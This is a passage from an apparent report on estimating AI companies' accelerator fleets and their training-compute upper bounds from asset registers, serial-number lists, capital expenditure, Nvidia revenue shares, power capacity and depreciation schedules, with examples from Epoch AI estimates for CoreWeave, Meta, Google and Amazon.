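When a company pays to replace part of a machine, it normally adds the cost of the new part and removes the remaining book value of the old one. If it can't work out the old value, it may estimate it from the price of the new part. This keeps the recorded value roughly right without anyone having to identify which chip was removed. A free replacement under warranty has no purchase price, so it may not change the register. The company records day-to-day repairs, including small parts, as expenses.

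The standard dates a disposal from when the recipient gains control of the item, even if the item doesn't move. In a sale and leaseback, for example, a company sells equipment and immediately rents it from the new owner, so chips can disappear from the company's register while they continue to train its models in the same room. For each large disposal, a checker should ask who acquired the hardware and where it is now.

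Scrapping and losses are harder to confirm than sales because there may be no buyer with a matching record. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires US government contractors to investigate missing property and report the quantity, cause and last known location to the agency. A private developer's only record may be a line in its register showing that it wrote off 200 servers.

### Why a line in a register is not a chip

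The IASB standard leaves each company to judge what counts as a single item. One company might enter each eight-chip server as one item, while another enters a whole rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, so 500 lines in a register could represent 4,000 accelerators at one company and 36,000 at another.

A company may also record one machine on several lines. The standard requires it to depreciate a part separately if the part's cost is significant relative to the whole, as with an aircraft's airframe and engines, although it can group parts that share a useful life and depreciation method. A rack could then have one entry for its computing equipment and another for its power supply or cooling, and a checker who counted lines would count the rack twice.

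Costs are also hard to convert into chip counts. The IASB's *IAS 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (2026) requires companies to include import duties and the direct costs of getting an asset into place and ready for use, and to deduct trade discounts. The recorded cost may also include networking equipment. A 2025 Financial Times report put Oracle's spending on 400,000 GB200 chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, at $40 billion. Epoch AI found the two numbers hard to reconcile, because GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per chip including networking, or about $20 billion in all. It suggests that the $40 billion may cover a later expansion or other kinds of equipment. Dividing $40 billion by $50,000 per chip would give 800,000 chips, twice the reported number.

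A register entry such as "GPU servers, building 2" also leaves out the chip type. Epoch counts the roughly 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Abilene in September 2025 as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so mistaking Blackwells for H100s would make an upper bound on compute 2.5 times too low.

New hardware may be recorded in a different account. Depreciation begins when an asset is in the location and condition needed to operate as management intended. Until then, the company can hold its cost in an account for assets under construction, often together with the unfinished building. International rules require companies to disclose how much they have spent on assets under construction, but this is a sum of money, not a list of machines. In the worked example, the 8,000 uninstalled chips would probably be in this account, so a checker who asked only for the register of assets in use would find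 55,000 chips instead of 63,000.

Engineers may train models on hardware that is still in the construction account, before its official in-service date. The international standard has a rule for products that a company makes and sells while still testing new equipment. A checker should therefore ask for the construction account as well as the register, and for the date each cluster first ran a job.

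### What a serial-number list adds

A serial-number list can fix most of these problems because it has one row per device. Ideally, each row gives the accelerator's serial number and model, its server and site, and its delivery, in-service and disposal dates. The US federal regulation *41 C.F.R. § 109-1.5108* lists similar fields for contractors that hold Energy Department property: the manufacturer's model and serial number, the physical location, the person responsible and the item's status, such as active, in storage or excess. The status field would distinguish the 54,000 usable chips in the example from the spares and the uninstalled ones.

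A serial-number list must cover the accelerators themselves to reveal swaps, or chips that someone has removed and sold. A list of servers will not reveal these, because a server keeps its serial number when a technician replaces or removes an accelerator inside it. A list of servers is enough to count the accelerators if every server of a given model holds the same number of them.

A list of individual devices makes it possible to check the roll-forward by serial number as well as by total. If the company in the example forgot to record the sale of 500 chips and the purchase of 500 others, the two errors would cancel and the closing total would still be 63,000. Comparing serial numbers would expose both errors, because the list would include 500 chips that are no longer in the data centre and omit 500 that are. Over the full period, the company's records should contain 67,200 different serial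 numbers, covering the original 40,000 chips, the 26,000 new ones and the 1,200 replacements.

Mismatches between the developer's list and other records have innocent explanations as well as suspicious ones:

| Serial number found in | But missing from | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's shipping list | Developer's list | Still in transit, delivered to an affiliate, resold, or left out |
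| Developer's list | Supplier's shipping list | Bought second-hand or from another supplier, mistyped, or invented |
| Developer's list | Data centre | Away for repair, in storage, sold, or never there |
| Data centre | Developer's list | Rented, a recent warranty replacement, or left out |

Comparing serial numbers across registers also reveals chips that have been counted twice, so the duplicates can be removed. For example, if a parent company and its subsidiary both list the same 10,000 chips, adding their registers together overstates the group's fleet by 10,000.

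A serial-number list from the developer is an internal record, and the developer could invent plausible numbers. The list is much stronger evidence when the checker can compare it with the manufacturer's own list and with a sample of serial numbers read from the devices themselves. The manufacturer's list should cover shipments rather than production, since Nvidia alone held $21 billion of unsold or undelivered inventory at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

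### From order to operation

Purchase dates can mislead even when the list of chips is perfect, because developers commit to hardware long before they can use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the filing links Anthropic's recent gains in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity purchased 12 to 18 months ahead. A checker who treated the order date as the start of service could credit a developer with more than a year of computing that never happened.

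Sales figures are more accurate, but they still count chips before they are installed. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a server maker. Assembly and delivery to the final owner take more time, and installation can take further weeks or months. By contrast, estimates based on working data centres miss chips that have arrived but are not yet running. Epoch uses this method for xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and notes that it usually underestimates how many chips the company owns for this reason.

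In its model of CoreWeave, Epoch assumes that the median delay between Nvidia selling chips and CoreWeave deploying them was one quarter in the first half of 2025 and fell to about five weeks by the end of the year. The longer figure agrees with CoreWeave's own presentations, which indicated three months between buying GPUs and earning revenue from them. The shorter figure relies more on inference. Chips cost at least $30,000 each, so storing a full quarter's purchases would have tied up billions of dollars. CoreWeave's managers also reported installing more than 50,000 chips of one type within weeks of getting access to the data-centre facilities they needed.

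If the 26,000 new chips in the invented example were H100s, counting them from delivery would add 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP to the upper bound on 16-bit compute for every 90 days between delivery and first use. A five-week delay would add about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The checker can tighten the bound with evidence of when the machines first ran, such as power readings or job logs.

Chips waiting for installation can also make a total confusing. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025 and another 79,000 waiting for power. These add up to 576,000, but Epoch gives a total of only about 520,000. The most likely explanation is that the 79,000 figure is in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch's assumptions about CoreWeave's new power capacity imply roughly 26,000 to 38,000 waiting chips, mostly Blackwells, which would amount to something like 79,000 H100-equivalents.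 Adding the physical chips to those in operation would give a total of 523,000 to 535,000, much closer to Epoch's.

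## How many accelerators can be inferred from a company's published accounts?

An outsider who can't see a company's asset register has to work from published totals. Listed companies report their spending, their suppliers report their sales, and some cloud companies report how much electricity their data centres can use. With a few assumptions, a checker can convert each of these figures into a chip count.

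### From capital expenditure to chips

Capital expenditure is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. To estimate accelerators from it, a checker subtracts the land, buildings and power equipment, then the ordinary servers, and divides the rest by the installed price of an accelerator. The installed price includes the accelerator's share of the server and the network. The company in this example is invented:

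| | Low count | Central | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Land, buildings and power | −$18 billion | −$14 billion | −$10 billion |
| Ordinary servers and other equipment | −$8 billion | −$6 billion | −$4 billion |
| Left for accelerators | $14 billion | $20 billion | $26 billion |
| Installed price | $60,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| **Accelerators** | **233,000** | **400,000** | **650,000** |

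No single assumption changes very much between the columns, but the highest count is almost three times the lowest.

A company's reported capital expenditure may include spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership notes that the largest cloud companies don't disclose how much of their capital expenditure goes to AI, and that a large minority of Amazon's pays for warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Capital expenditure also shows only what the company added in one period, so the checker has to include earlier years and decide how long the older chips stayed in service.

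The deduction for buildings varies by company. Oracle told investors that the vast majority of its capital expenditure is for equipment, because its data centre leases cover the land, buildings and power. Its capital expenditure was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Deducting a third of that for buildings would lower the estimate by about 230,000 accelerators, at $50,000 each.

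Ordinary servers are harder to deduct because companies rarely report them separately. Oracle has said that AI is not the only source of growth in its cloud business, so some of its new equipment presumably serves other customers. Failing to deduct ordinary servers makes the accelerator count too high.

Dividing a company's spending on complete systems by the price of a bare chip can double the estimated number of accelerators. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave's GPUs were worth about $7.5 billion at the end of 2024 and that the complete systems cost around $15 billion, which works out to $30,000 per GPU alone and $60,000 per GPU installed.

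A checker who needs an upper bound should make the smallest plausible deductions and use the lowest plausible price. In the example, this gives 650,000 accelerators, plus any the company already had.

### From Nvidia's revenue to its customers' chips

Epoch AI instead starts from the seller, estimating what share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from each large customer. It applies those shares to its own estimates of how many chips Nvidia sold, then makes a small correction because the largest customers pay less per chip.

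Nvidia does not publish revenue shares for named customers, but it regularly gives a combined share for the largest ones. For most of 2025 it attributed about 50% of data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. Since the percentage barely changed when Meta was added, the combined share of the five companies must have fallen. Epoch AI therefore reduced each company's share for that quarter until the total was 53%.

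Even these percentages are partly estimates, because Nvidia infers the final buyer of chips sold through server makers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

To divide the total among the companies, Epoch AI relies mainly on financial analysts at Bloomberg and on the research firm Omdia:

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same share, 2025 |
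|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | No figure | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are lower partly because they are based on Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as gaming chips. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that total in 2024, so Epoch AI divides the analysts' percentages by 0.88.

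Omdia's counts provide less independent support than they seem to. Epoch AI scales them so that the five companies together account for 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to agree with Bloomberg's. After this scaling, the counts can support the claim that Microsoft bought about twice as many chips as Meta, but not an estimate of how many either bought. The unscaled counts are lower than Epoch's method would give. Epoch thinks Nvidia sold roughly 2.7 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024. Microsoft's 21% share would be about 570,000, compared with Omdia's 485,000. The comparison is rough because the 2.7 million may include versions made for China and Omdia may have counted only part of the year.

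The discount correction is simple algebra. Let h be the hyperscalers' share of the market and d their discount. If everyone else pays a price P, the hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) and the average price is P(1 − hd). Compared with a buyer who pays the average price, a hyperscaler gets more chips per dollar by a factor of

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

Epoch AI sets h at about 50% and d at 5% to 10%, based on reporting by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The factor is then 1.03 to 1.06, so Microsoft's 21% of the revenue corresponds to about 22% of the chips. This adjustment is much smaller than the uncertainty in the 21%.

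Converting revenue shares into chips also requires an assumption about what each company bought. Epoch AI assumes that American hyperscalers buy the same mix of chip types as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that they spend a similar proportion on networking. A company that bought a larger share of the newest and most expensive chips would have fewer chips than estimated.

The estimates of Nvidia's total sales are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals in which the top is typically about twice the bottom, although it reports the most confidence in its Nvidia figures.

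### How spending changed Meta's share

Epoch AI checks its estimates for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, by comparing their estimated spending on Nvidia products with their total capital expenditure. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch considered this unlikely, since Meta's total capital expenditure was growing quickly, presumably because of AI. It therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%, so that Nvidia products make up a slightly larger part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 than in 2024.

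Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $200 billion in 2025. If Meta accounted for 11% of that, it spent $22 billion, or 31% of its $72 billion in capital expenditure. A 13% share would be $26 billion, or 36%. Meta's accounts don't rule out the lower figure, because it could have spent more on buildings or on other companies' chips, and it has also deployed hundreds of thousands of accelerators of its own design. When Epoch AI tried to estimate Nvidia purchases directly from capital expenditure, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both roughly 15% below the shares it adopted.

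Epoch AI calculates that Oracle's share of 7–8% amounted to just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, raising Meta's share from 11% to 13% added about 130,000 H100-equivalents to its estimated purchases over the same months. The 13% is partly based on capital expenditure, so a checker can't treat Meta's spending as independent confirmation of it.

### CoreWeave: from megawatts to chips

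CoreWeave allows a better test, because it has published both the number of GPUs it was running and the power available to them. The figures in its 2025 stock-market filing, as Epoch AI gives them, are:

| End of year | GPUs | Power | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

The averages include older, less power-hungry chips, so Epoch AI uses only the growth during 2024. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, and

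290,000,000 W / 197,000 ≈ 1,472 W per GPU

An H100 is rated at 700 W, but the total power per H100 also includes the other parts of the server, the network and other computing equipment. Epoch AI checks this total against equipment specifications. An H100's share of its server uses 1,275 W, and adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 1,454 W.

The filing doesn't support four digits of precision in the 1,472 W figure, because CoreWeave reported only "more than" 250,000 GPUs and "more than" 360 MW. If it had 255,000 GPUs, the result would be 1,436 W. Epoch AI also assumes that no GPUs were retired and that virtually all those added in 2024 were Hoppers, but The Next Platform says the fleet already included some newer GB200s.

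The figure fits the previous year fairly well. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023, which freed about 5 MW and left 65 MW for new H100s. At 1,472 W each, that is about 44,200 chips. Adding the 8,500 older chips still running gives 52,700, close to the 53,000 that CoreWeave disclosed.

CoreWeave reported its power capacity but not its GPU counts in its 2025 quarterly results. Capacity rose from 360 MW to 420, 470, 590 and then 850 MW, an increase of 490 MW. The number of chips this could support depends on their type. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newer B200 needs 2,080 W and the B300 needs 2,258 W. CoreWeave would have added about 333,000 chips if they were all H100s, or 217,000 if they were all B300s.

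To choose a figure within that range, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold to all its customers outside China, and allows for a delay between sale and installation. It weights the mix by power because a B300 uses more power than an H100. It estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs, bringing the total in operation at the end of 2025 to about 497,000, or 781,000 H100-equivalents.

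The stated 90% interval for the new GPUs is only 237,000 to 258,000. Epoch AI's simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power used by the B200 and B300, but not the assumption that CoreWeave's purchases follow Nvidia's overall sales. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes the company as consistently the first to bring new hardware to market. If B200s and B300s made up a larger share of its purchases than of Nvidia's overall sales, CoreWeave had fewer GPUs than Epoch estimates but more computing capacity, because the newer chips perform more calculations per watt.

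Epoch AI also assumes that CoreWeave's power figures cover only computing equipment, not cooling or other building systems. If the figures included those systems, the estimate of 1,472 W per H100 would already account for them, because it comes from the same disclosures. The B200 and B300 estimates come from equipment specifications, so they would be too low and the accelerator count for 2025 would be too high.

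### Do CoreWeave's other figures agree?

Epoch AI checks the count against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes the company rents out H100s and H200s for $2 an hour and the newer chips for $3, that customers use 80% of the available hours, and that new GPUs arrive steadily through each quarter. These assumptions give revenue of about $4.93 billion for 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.131 billion, about 4% more.

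The agreement is reassuring, but it mostly reflects the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed, rather than the new ones estimated for 2025. At $2 an hour and 80% use, the disclosed GPUs would earn about $3.5 billion in a year. Only about $1.4 billion of the modelled revenue depends on the 2025 estimate, so a 20% error in the number of new GPUs would change the total by about 6%, which a small change in the assumed rental price could offset.

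Epoch AI estimates that the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides computing capacity for OpenAI, has about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Abilene uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300), while about half of CoreWeave's GPUs are Hoppers, which need more power for the same computing capacity. A fairer comparison therefore applies the Abilene ratio only to the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025. CoreWeave's total is then about 673,000 H100-equivalents, 14% below Epoch's estimate. Applying the ratio to all of CoreWeave's 850 MW gives 734,000, only 6% below the estimate, but ignores the difference in chips. One possible explanation for the 14% gap is that Abilene was not yet using all its available power.

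Epoch AI's figure of 79,000 for the GPUs that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed does not fit its total of about 520,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records other corrections in April 2026 but none for CoreWeave. The 79,000 may be in H100-equivalents, or it may be the number of GPUs needed for all of CoreWeave's expected expansion in the first quarter of 2026. That expansion was 145 to 200 MW, and the midpoint would power about 78,000 GPUs at 2,200 W each. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave had bought only about 40% of them, or roughly 31,000, by the end of December. Both explanations give about the same number of waiting GPUs and a total not far above 520,000, so a checker should not simply add the 79,000 to the GPUs in operation.

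The Energy Mag (2026) reports that CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW in the second quarter of 2026 and reached 1.5 GW. CoreWeave (2026) put its active power at more than 1.7 GW after the third quarter, double the amount at the start of the year. If the extra 850 MW went entirely to B200s and B300s, it would support between 376,000 and 409,000 more GPUs and bring CoreWeave's total to roughly 900,000.

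That total is less reliable than the one for 2025. CoreWeave has started to install Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, and each recent generation has used more power per chip than the one before. If Rubin does too, 900,000 is too high. The revenue check also needs new prices, because CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Using rates of $2 and $3 an hour would therefore overstate the number of GPUs.

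CoreWeave also shows how unreliable capital expenditure can be without a chip count to calibrate it. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood gives its infrastructure spending for 2023 and 2024 from the company's filing, and Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives capital expenditure for 2025:

| Year | Spending | Net GPUs added | Spending per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.1 billion | 36,000 | $86,000 |
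| 2024 | $8.7 billion | 197,000 | $44,000 |
| 2025 | $14.9 billion | 247,000 (estimate) | $60,000 |

Applying the 2023 ratio to 2024 spending gives about 101,000 new GPUs, half the true number. Applying the 2024 ratio to 2025 spending gives 337,000, over a third more than the estimate based on power. Some of the variation probably comes from paying for equipment in one year and installing it in the next, some from retirements and some from the higher price of Blackwells. The spending figures may also cover slightly different items, since those for 2023 and 2024 include software. The ratio varies this much even though CoreWeave should be an easy case, since almost all of its business is renting out AI hardware.

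### Meta's purchase plan of January 2024

Companies occasionally announce a chip count. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year and to have computing capacity equal to 600,000 of them by year-end. Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it reached or exceeded this goal and may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells than it expected.

Later estimates are mostly lower than the plan. Omdia's estimate of 224,000 Nvidia chips for Meta in 2024 is about a third below it, and applying Epoch's 11% share for Meta to 2.7 million Hoppers gives roughly 300,000. The 600,000 figure can't be compared with either estimate because it covers the capacity of Meta's whole fleet, including chips it already had and chips of other types. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B don't show how many it bought, since they are less than 5% of the planned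 purchase.

Omdia's count is 116,000 chips below the 340,000 Meta planned. If those 116,000 were H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, they could perform 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, almost nine times the threshold in California and New York. A checker should record the 340,000 as a plan and look for evidence of delivery before treating it as a purchase. The checker also shouldn't treat it as a maximum, because Meta could have bought more than it planned.

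### Why Google and Amazon are harder to read

Google and Amazon design many of their own accelerators, so Nvidia's revenue reflects only part of their fleets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of these (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

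Capital expenditure is little help in estimating how many of each chip a company has when it uses both Nvidia's chips and its own. Google's capital expenditure was about $90 billion in 2025, some $18 billion more than Meta's, although analysts believe Google bought less from Nvidia. Epoch AI considers this plausible because Google probably spent well over $18 billion on TPUs and the data centres that house them. The same total would also be compatible with many other divisions of spending between TPUs and Nvidia chips.

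Google also pays much less per chip than the $30,000 estimated for CoreWeave's GPUs. In 2025 it spent $12–13 billion on roughly 2 million TPUs, or a little over $6,000 each. Both per-chip figures exclude servers and networks. Dividing Google's TPU spending by $30,000 would give about 420,000 chips, around a fifth of the real number.

Even the $6,000 figure rests on indirect evidence, because outsiders can't see the terms on which Google buys the chips through Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that it lowered its estimate of Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs for the 2023 financial year from 65–75% to 55–70%. If each chip costs the same to make, moving from the old midpoint to the new one lowers the price by a fifth, so the same revenue pays for 25% more chips.

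Epoch AI is less confident about its estimates for Amazon's Trainium than for any other chip line. Large data centres known to contain Trainium chips provide a firm minimum, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence. Epoch first inferred about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from one large Amazon project. After it began using Amazon's own volume figures, it lowered the estimate to about 1.4 million. A checker using the original number would have counted nearly 80% more Trainium2 chips than the revised estimate supports.

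Until 2025, analysts could safely attribute every TPU to Google. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion worth of them, and deliveries may have begun in January 2026. Broadcom's sales will therefore no longer give a figure for Google alone.

### Using these estimates in an upper bound

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports medians as its main figures, so under its model the true number is as likely to be above each figure as below it. The top of the 90% interval is a better upper bound, although the model still gives a 5% chance that the true number is higher, and the interval does not cover mistakes in the model itself. For example, until April 2026 the estimates overstated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category.

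Adding up the estimates for several companies does not necessarily cancel their errors. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the estimates share the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. If the estimate of that total is 20% too high, the Nvidia estimates for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon will all tend to be too high.

Chip sales also exceed working capacity. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months. An upper bound based on sales is therefore loose, but unlikely to understate working capacity.

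Epoch AI warns against using its figures to understand a company's assets from a financial perspective. It assigns ownership informally and may credit a company with hardware that outside investors partly own. Its figures can therefore differ from the company's asset register even if both are accurate. It also counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the developer that uses them.

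For the largest owners, uncertainty about the number of accelerators hardly affects a check against the legal thresholds. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents could perform about 7.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at peak 8-bit speed. Even if the true number were half as large, the upper bound would be almost 400 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A more accurate count would matter for developers with much smaller fleets, but these are often private companies and may publish no detailed accounts.

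## What does depreciation reveal about the age and retirement of hardware?

Spending figures give a rough idea of how many accelerators a company bought, but not how long they have been running. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, so the depreciation charged so far is a clue to how long the server has been in service.

### From an annual charge to an average age

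Under straight-line depreciation, the usual method, the company charges the same amount every year. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, for which the annual charge is $10,000. Accumulated depreciation is the total charged to date, and book value is the cost minus that total.

Suppose a company owns equipment that cost $12 billion and has a six-year life. The annual charge is $2 billion. If the accumulated depreciation is $3 billion, then

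average age ≈ accumulated depreciation / annual charge = $3 billion / $2 billion = 1.5 years

This works because each machine adds one annual charge to the accumulated total for every year in service. The result is an average weighted by cost, so one $4 million rack counts as much as 100 servers at $40,000 each.

Very different fleets can have the same average age. All the equipment in the example might be 18 months old, or half might be six months old and the other half two and a half years old. A training run a year ago could have used all of the first fleet but only half of the second.

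Rapid growth also inflates the estimated age. In the mixed-age fleet, the newer $6 billion of equipment was in service for only half of the past year, so the company reports a depreciation charge of $1.5 billion for the year. Dividing the $3 billion of accumulated depreciation by that charge gives an average age of two years instead of 1.5. Using four times the latest quarter's charge instead largely avoids this error.

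### When a company changes the useful life

If the company in the example had assumed a five-year life from the start, the charge would be $2.4 billion a year for the same machines. A company that shortens the life later spreads the remaining book value over the time left and doesn't restate earlier years. If all the equipment is 18 months old, the new charge is $9 billion over 3.5 years, or about $2.6 billion a year. The formula then gives an average age of 1.2 years, so the fleet appears four months younger than it is.

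Amazon (2026) gives its current depreciation policy in its annual report for 2025. *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, by the data firm Hudson Labs, quotes the company's earlier filings. Hudson Labs has also compiled the policies of Microsoft and Meta. The figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from TechRadar's *Amazon thinks it can save millions* and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

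| Company | Life of servers | Earlier changes | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | 4 to 5 years in 2022, then 5 to 6 in 2024 | 6 to 5 years for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 4 to 6 years in fiscal 2023 | None for servers; buildings 15 to 25 years, July 2026 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | 4 to 6 years in 2023 | None by November 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | 4 to 5 years in 2023 | 5 to 5.5 years, January 2025 |

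Among specialist AI cloud companies, SiliconANGLE gives six years for CoreWeave, five for Lambda and four for Nebius.

Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to better hardware, software and data-centre design, and its 2025 reduction to faster technological development, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate in the same month as Amazon's reduction, citing an assessment of useful lives. Both companies buy Nvidia chips in large numbers, so their opposite decisions suggest that a reported useful life is not a reliable measure of how long the machines last.

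According to Hudson Labs, the longer useful life lowered Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. A checker who overlooked the change could mistake that for about $16 billion less equipment in service. At $50,000 per installed accelerator, the error would be about 320,000 accelerators.

Microsoft's latest change lengthens the assumed life of its buildings, but it also affects figures a checker might use for servers. Finance chief Amy Hood said the longer life reflects the company's "operating history and expected use of these assets", CFO Dive reports. The investor newsletter techstock01 quotes her in *Microsoft* as expecting more data-centre leases to become operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of capital expenditure. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so Microsoft is less likely to account for it like a purchase. Its reported capital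 expenditure can therefore fall even if it buys just as many chips.

### What a jump in the charge can mean

Depreciation starts when equipment enters service, so a sudden rise in the charge often means new machines are in use. Hudson Labs gives the quarterly depreciation and amortisation of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as $2.8 billion in early 2024, $4.4 billion a year later and $7.3 billion in early 2026.

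The second increase, of $2.9 billion a quarter, amounts to $11.5 billion a year. Equipment depreciated over five to six years would have to cost $58–69 billion to produce that charge. Amazon's annual report shows the recorded cost of its servers and networking equipment rising by $59 billion during 2025, which is within that range. The agreement is partly luck, because the AWS charge includes buildings and the two periods differ by three months.

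The checker first has to remove the effect of any change in useful life. For the first quarter of 2025, Amazon put that effect at $217 million, about 14% of the rise in AWS depreciation from a year earlier.

A higher depreciation charge can also mean that a company is about to retire machines. Amazon's 2024 annual report says the company decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, separately from the change to a five-year life. When a company plans to retire a machine sooner, it must spread the remaining book value over a shorter period. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024 and expected about $600 million more in 2025. It gave the pace of AI development as the reason for this decision too.

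A reader who mistook the $920 million for the first quarterly charge on new six-year equipment would conclude that $22 billion worth of servers had just arrived. The original cost of the equipment Amazon was retiring is harder to work out because it depends on how much of the equipment's life was left. The charges add up to about $1.5 billion, which would be the book value of equipment that originally cost $3 billion if half its life was left, or $9 billion if a sixth was left. The filing doesn't give the number of machines or separate accelerators from ordinary servers.

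Accumulated depreciation gives another rough measure of retirements. Amazon began 2025 with $141.4 billion of accumulated depreciation on all its property and equipment, charged another $41.9 billion during the year and ended with $177.1 billion. Ignoring currency movements, it must have removed about $6.2 billion when it disposed of assets. Those assets originally cost at least that much, but they could include warehouse equipment as well as servers.

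### Is six years too long?

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of depreciating their AI hardware over unrealistically long lives, given that Nvidia's product cycle is only two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, which would overstate their reported profits.

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen chips last and how heavily they use them, according to National Law Review. *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pointed to its five-year customer contracts and to older chips that had kept 95% of their value. In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said GPUs actually last eight years or more, according to *Nvidia* (2026), an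 article on the technology site iXBT. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, Nvidia wants its chips to look like durable investments, and the cloud companies report higher profits when they assume longer useful lives for their hardware.

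The evidence on physical wear mostly favours the companies. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google and Microsoft withdrew three older Nvidia chips from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, for reasons other than failure. He also cites records from Delta, a supercomputer at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Its operators replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. These rates rest on only six replacements, and the H100 records cover just 146 days, so they are weak evidence of wear in the fifth or sixth year.

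A much higher figure in circulation, 9% a year, comes from 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s, during which Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory. Zeoli points out that these interruptions were not replacements and that a restart fixes most memory errors. At a loss rate of 0.82% a year, about 95% of a batch of H100s would still be working after six years, compared with 57% if each of Meta's interruptions had meant a lost chip.

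BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an anonymous Google engineer's claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. It also quotes Amin Vahdat, a Google executive, as saying that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are still fully used. TPUs are a different kind of chip, but Vahdat was describing his own company's fleet, and his statement deserves more weight than an anonymous one.

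The dispute over value matters little for a compute check, because an H100 that no longer earns enough to justify its book value has the same peak speed as when it arrived. Its useful life matters only if it indicates when the owner will switch the chip off or get rid of it, and even then it may have little effect on the total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. If a company tripled its purchases every year, the latest three years would account for 96% of the capacity it had bought in six. If purchases doubled each year, the share would be 89%. A company with flat purchases would lose half its capacity by retiring chips after three years instead of six.

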